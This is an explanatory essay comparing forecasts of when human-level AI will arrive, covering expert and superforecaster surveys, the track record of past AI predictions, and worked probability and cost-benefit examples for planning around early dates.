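The fastest version of the schedule ends in November 2028, more than 20 years before the date a typical expert on the LEAP panel gives for AGI. Averaging the two dates would be a mistake, because the first is a conditional minimum and the second is a median. Someone who starts from the later date needs to know how forecasters arrived at it, how accurate such forecasts have been, and how likely the fast schedule's conditions are.

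### What typical forecasts say

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked them for the year, assuming that this happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

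The experts gave 2050 as their median on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, so their true median is later. Multiplying by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the median probability and the median year may come from different people.

The wording also makes the dates later than the arrival of AGI, because a majority of the panel has to notice and agree. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises another LEAP question on similar grounds. That question asked what share of panellists in 2030 would describe progress as "rapid", but LEAP's team presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ a lot. If there is a 30% chance that progress is so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise a fifth of the panel does, the expected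 share is 44%. LEAP's team corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings hold.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Their definition of AGI has four conditions, including general robotic skill, but none covers long projects or new scientific ideas. An AI could therefore meet the definition without being able to do most remote jobs, while an AI that was an excellent researcher but couldn't control a robot would fail.

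| Who forecast, and when | What they forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, assuming it does before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | AGI with four conditions, including robotic skill | 2029 | 2033 |
| 33 superforecasters, 2022 | The same definition as Metaculus | 2048 | – |
| Samotsvety, a group of top forecasters with a strong interest in AI, 2023 | The same definition as Metaculus | About 2029 | – |
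| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at all tasks | Early 2030s | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in all occupations | – | 2116 |

Three of these groups used the same definition, yet their 25% dates differ by about 19 years. Timing explains some of the gap, since the 33 superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out. But 80,000 Hours also notes that the groups with early dates are made up of people who chose to spend their time thinking about AI. They may know more, or they may have become interested because they already expected human-level AI soon.

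AI companies' staff are an extreme case. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Staff can see models that the public can't, but they also work in the jobs that AI is automating fastest, and many have a financial stake in the company's success.

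None of the forecasts in the table reflects METR's November report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues moved their SAR forecast to 2027 in response, and they had already moved their coding forecasts to earlier dates in April. Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. LEAP's next answers will very likely be earlier too, though probably by much less.

### Why two wordings gave answers 69 years apart

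*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,714 answers to the 2023 survey's question about all tasks and 774 to its question about all occupations. The gap between the answers to the two questions exceeded 60 years in all three rounds of the survey (2016, 2022 and 2023), so it is not explained by who happened to answer.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ, but they describe several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation harder to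 believe. Respondents may also have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or assumed that employers must actually have replaced the workers, although both questions told them to think only about feasibility.

The survey can't separate these explanations, but a future round could if both questions included the same instruction about disruption and each came after questions about surgeons and truck drivers.

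The way researchers combine the answers may widen the gap. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each set of points and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. The average can be unstable. If 51% of respondents were sure of 2040 and 49% were sure of 2200, the average would reach 50% in 2040, but moving two respondents in a hundred from 2040 to 2200 would delay that to 2200.

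Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave a year for each probability, and half gave a probability for each of several years. For all tasks, forecasts from people who named years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, while forecasts from people who named probabilities reached it after 34. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

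The two forecasts are much closer at their early ends. The 10% dates are 2027 for all tasks and 2037 for all occupations, a gap of 10 years instead of 69. The puzzling 2116 date therefore matters less to someone concerned about early arrival. The survey is often quoted for its late median, but it also gave a 10% chance of machines beating people at every task by 2027.

### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

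In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd is on the LEAP panel and included his own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
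| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
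| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast comes from the 2024 round of the researchers' survey, presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The forecast was wrong by about 28 years. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance that the predicted event would happen by December 2027.

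Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only AI company leaders overestimated it, slightly. What company leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

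Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. So the record shows that people underestimated what AI could do, but it provides less evidence about how quickly AI changes the world around it.

Forecasters made these errors partly because they were reluctant to believe that a recent acceleration would last. Todd says he often picked a number halfway between the old, slower trend and the new one. LEAP's experts seem to have been even more cautious. On 20 April 2026 the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies one doubling every seven months, slower even than METR's average since 2019. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos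 model.

An older tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had a similar result. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part, forecasting AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found the two groups equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. Language models did much better than the forecasters expected on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. A strong record in other fields evidently didn't keep people from underestimating AI.

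Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The worst miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Todd therefore exaggerates a little in scoring almost everyone as wrong, though most of the errors Epoch AI found were also underestimates.

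The six missed forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than to six, because they all missed for the same reason. Progress has been faster since 2024, which raised scores in mathematics and programming and brought in the revenue.

### Why accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over

Predictions of human-level AI itself have a much worse record, with errors in the opposite direction. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's prediction as a miss, along with Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Of the five predictions it has settled, four failed. But the site collects the most publicized predictions, which tend to be extreme, so this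 failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

Experts have not always predicted human-level AI too early. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series in 1972, and most thought that something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away. They were right, though their forecast was easier to get right because it had no upper limit.

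These two records are compatible. A benchmark is a fixed test on which AI already has a score, so forecasters can extend the trend. To forecast human-level AI, they also have to judge what score would be high enough and whether the benchmark covers what matters. Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work shows how those judgments can go wrong, because models that met most of the criteria still produced nothing it would have accepted unchanged.

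The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks. The same people gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. Their accuracy is a reason to trust their forecasts of the next year's scores, but it gives weaker support to the 2030 median, because no result in 2025 could test their view of how far human level was from the top of a benchmark.

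Correcting late forecasts by the size of past errors is also risky. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score for 2030, and AI systems almost reached it in about a quarter of the time. The same correction, applied to LEAP, would shrink 24 years (2026 to 2050) to about six and put AGI in 2032. That may be right, but it assumes that progress in research judgement and learning on the job will surprise people as much as progress in mathematics did, even though mathematics has answers that a computer can check.

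A more modest correction is easier to justify. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated progress on measurable skills should assume that those skills will keep improving at the recent pace, and keep their doubts for the parts of human-level AI that nobody can yet measure. They should also be suspicious if their forecasts keep moving in one direction, because if they can predict that they will soon expect an earlier date, they should expect it now. Metaculus forecasts went from about 50 years away in 2020 to less than ten, but in the year to February 2026 the predicted date moved two years further into the future, so the direction of the next change isn't obvious.

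### How a hard bound changes a forecast

A hard bound can only remove early dates. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2028, 13% during 2028 and 77% later. She then sees a proof that nobody can build it before January 2028. The 10% has to go, and the rest must again add up to 100%:

chance during 2028 = 13 / (13 + 77) = 14%

Her probability that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2028 falls from 23% to 14%. If she had given only 1% to the years before 2028, the proof would have barely changed her forecast. Either way, learning that human-level AI cannot arrive before 2028 is no reason to think it will arrive soon after.

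The proof may also change her mind about later dates. If it shows that some necessary step takes a year longer than she had assumed, every date in her forecast, including the median, should move later.

### How a conditional minimum changes a forecast

A conditional minimum matters in proportion to the chance that its conditions hold. Take a fast model, in which the conditions hold, and a slow model, in which they don't. The fast model gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028, and the slow one gives 5%. If the forecaster thinks the fast model is 40% likely to be right, then

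chance by the end of 2028 = 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%

| Weight on the fast model | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 40% | 23% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 100% | 50% |

Every 10 points of weight add 4.5 points to the answer. Two people who agree about both models but weight them differently can therefore reach answers that differ several-fold. To settle their disagreement, they need evidence about which model is right, rather than more argument about the details of the fast schedule.

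Some forecasters have given estimates close to this weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting specialists and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects.

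New evidence should change the weight. Suppose a forecaster started at 20% and thinks METR's findings at Anthropic were three times as likely if the fast model is right. The ratio is invented, and people who distrust the redacted evidence should choose a lower one. The new weight is

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%

and the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 rises from 14% to 24%. If the findings were equally likely under both models, the weight would not change at all, however impressive they seemed.

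AI may soon help with this step. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But he lists conditional questions among the open challenges, and what follows if research becomes automated is a conditional question.

A small weight on the fast model moves the early end of a forecast much more than the middle. A weight of 11% is enough to raise the chance by the end of 2028 to 10%, which makes it the forecast's 10th percentile. To see the effect on later dates, let the LEAP experts' 20% chance by 2039 stand for the slow model, and assume that in the fast model human-level AI has certainly arrived by then. With 11% weight on the fast model, the chance by 2039 is 29%, and the median is still in the 2040s or later. With 40% it is

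0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 20% = 52%

so the median moves from the late 2050s to before 2039.

This last figure is somewhat too high, because LEAP's experts had already allowed for fast progress when they gave their 20%. Such double counting can cause a larger error with short dates. Someone who has already reached 23% by mixing the two models, then reads about the fast schedule and mixes it in again at 40%, gets 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 23% = 34%, with no new evidence to justify the extra 11 points. A published forecast can serve as the slow model only after the estimator has removed any weight already included for the fast one.

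The two models must also describe the same event. Before mixing a schedule for TED-AI with LEAP's forecast of AGI, for example, an estimator has to convert one milestone to the other.

### When a 23% chance is enough to act

Someone who gives human-level AI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 still thinks it will probably not arrive by then. Whether to prepare for it arriving that soon is a separate question, which depends on how much money and effort preparation would take and what it would prevent.

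Suppose a government could protect hospitals and power grids against attacks by highly capable AI. The work costs $1 billion and takes three years. If human-level AI arrives at the end of 2028, attacks begin a year later, once criminals have systems as good as the leading company's. Protection would then prevent $10 billion of damage. These figures are invented, and for simplicity, any arrival by the end of 2028 is counted as happening at the end of that year.

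A government that starts in December 2026 finishes in December 2029, just in time. One that waits for human-level AI before starting finishes in December 2031, two years after the attacks begin. The expected benefit of starting now is

0.23 × $10 billion = $2.3 billion

which is more than twice the cost. The project pays for itself at any probability above 10%, so the government needs to put only 11% weight on the fast model. It can think the fast model is very probably wrong and still be right to start.

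If the protection cost $3 billion, the expected benefit would be too small to justify it. But the government doesn't have to commit all the money at once. Suppose the first year of work costs a fifth of the total, and by the end of that year everyone knows which model is right. The government then finishes the project if the fast model is right and stops if it isn't.

| Total cost | Expected gain from building straight through | Expected gain from deciding again after a year |
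|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $3 billion | –$0.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $6 billion | –$3.7 billion | –$1.1 billion |

For the $3 billion project, the first year costs $0.6 billion. The government then has a 40% chance of going on to pay the other $2.4 billion, for an expected benefit of $5 billion (50% × $10 billion). The expected net benefit of starting is 0.4 × ($5 billion − $2.4 billion) − $0.6 billion = $0.44 billion, so starting is worthwhile even though committing to the whole project isn't. If the project costs $6 billion, even the first year is too expensive.

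A year won't fully settle the question, so the true gain lies somewhere between the two columns. The table also includes no benefit from the work if human-level AI arrives later. Hospitals need protection against attackers at any date, so the government would probably do this work eventually, and only the extra cost of doing it early should count against it.

### For and against planning around the earliest dates

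The best argument for planning around early dates is that a government that prepares too early wastes some money, while one that prepares too late may have no way to catch up. For this reason, Chan and colleagues want governments to act before any acceleration is visible. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode, which nobody would board just because the experts disagree.

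The comparison works because staying on the ground causes little disruption. Some preparations for AI also cause little disruption, but others, such as halting research or rebuilding an industry's software in a hurry, would cause much more, as closing the airport would.

Early arrival also leaves other people less time to build safeguards. One organisation's work in 2027 will probably make little difference if human-level AI comes in 2045, because others will have had 19 years to prepare. The same work could matter much more if human-level AI comes in 2028, when few people will have prepared. An organisation can therefore reasonably spend a larger share of its effort on early dates than their probability alone suggests.

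Against this, a plan built around 2028 has a 77% chance of being wrong about the date, and a public false alarm can do lasting damage. Suppose that after a failed warning, governments are 10 percentage points less likely to act on a later one, and that acting then would prevent $50 billion of damage. The expected cost of the warning is

0.77 × 0.10 × $50 billion = $3.9 billion

which is more than the $2.3 billion that early protection was worth. This is an argument about how people describe the risk more than about whether to prepare. A government that announces a 23% chance, and says that it is buying insurance, has not made a failed prediction if 2028 passes quietly.

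Planning only for early dates also leads people to neglect work that takes years. Training a new generation of safety researchers might take six years, so it looks useless to someone who expects human-level AI by 2028, but it could be among the most valuable things to have started if human-level AI arrives in 2035. Hastily designed safeguards for today's systems may not suit the systems that eventually need them. And a company that believes its rivals are two years from human-level AI may cut its own safety testing.

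Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it would be too late for crucial events in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they come later. He worries that since METR's report some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. Few projects can meet both tests alone, but a set of projects can. Work that would help whenever these events come, such as better computer security, should come first because its value hardly depends on the forecast. Only the chance of early arrival can justify a measure that would be worthless after 2030.
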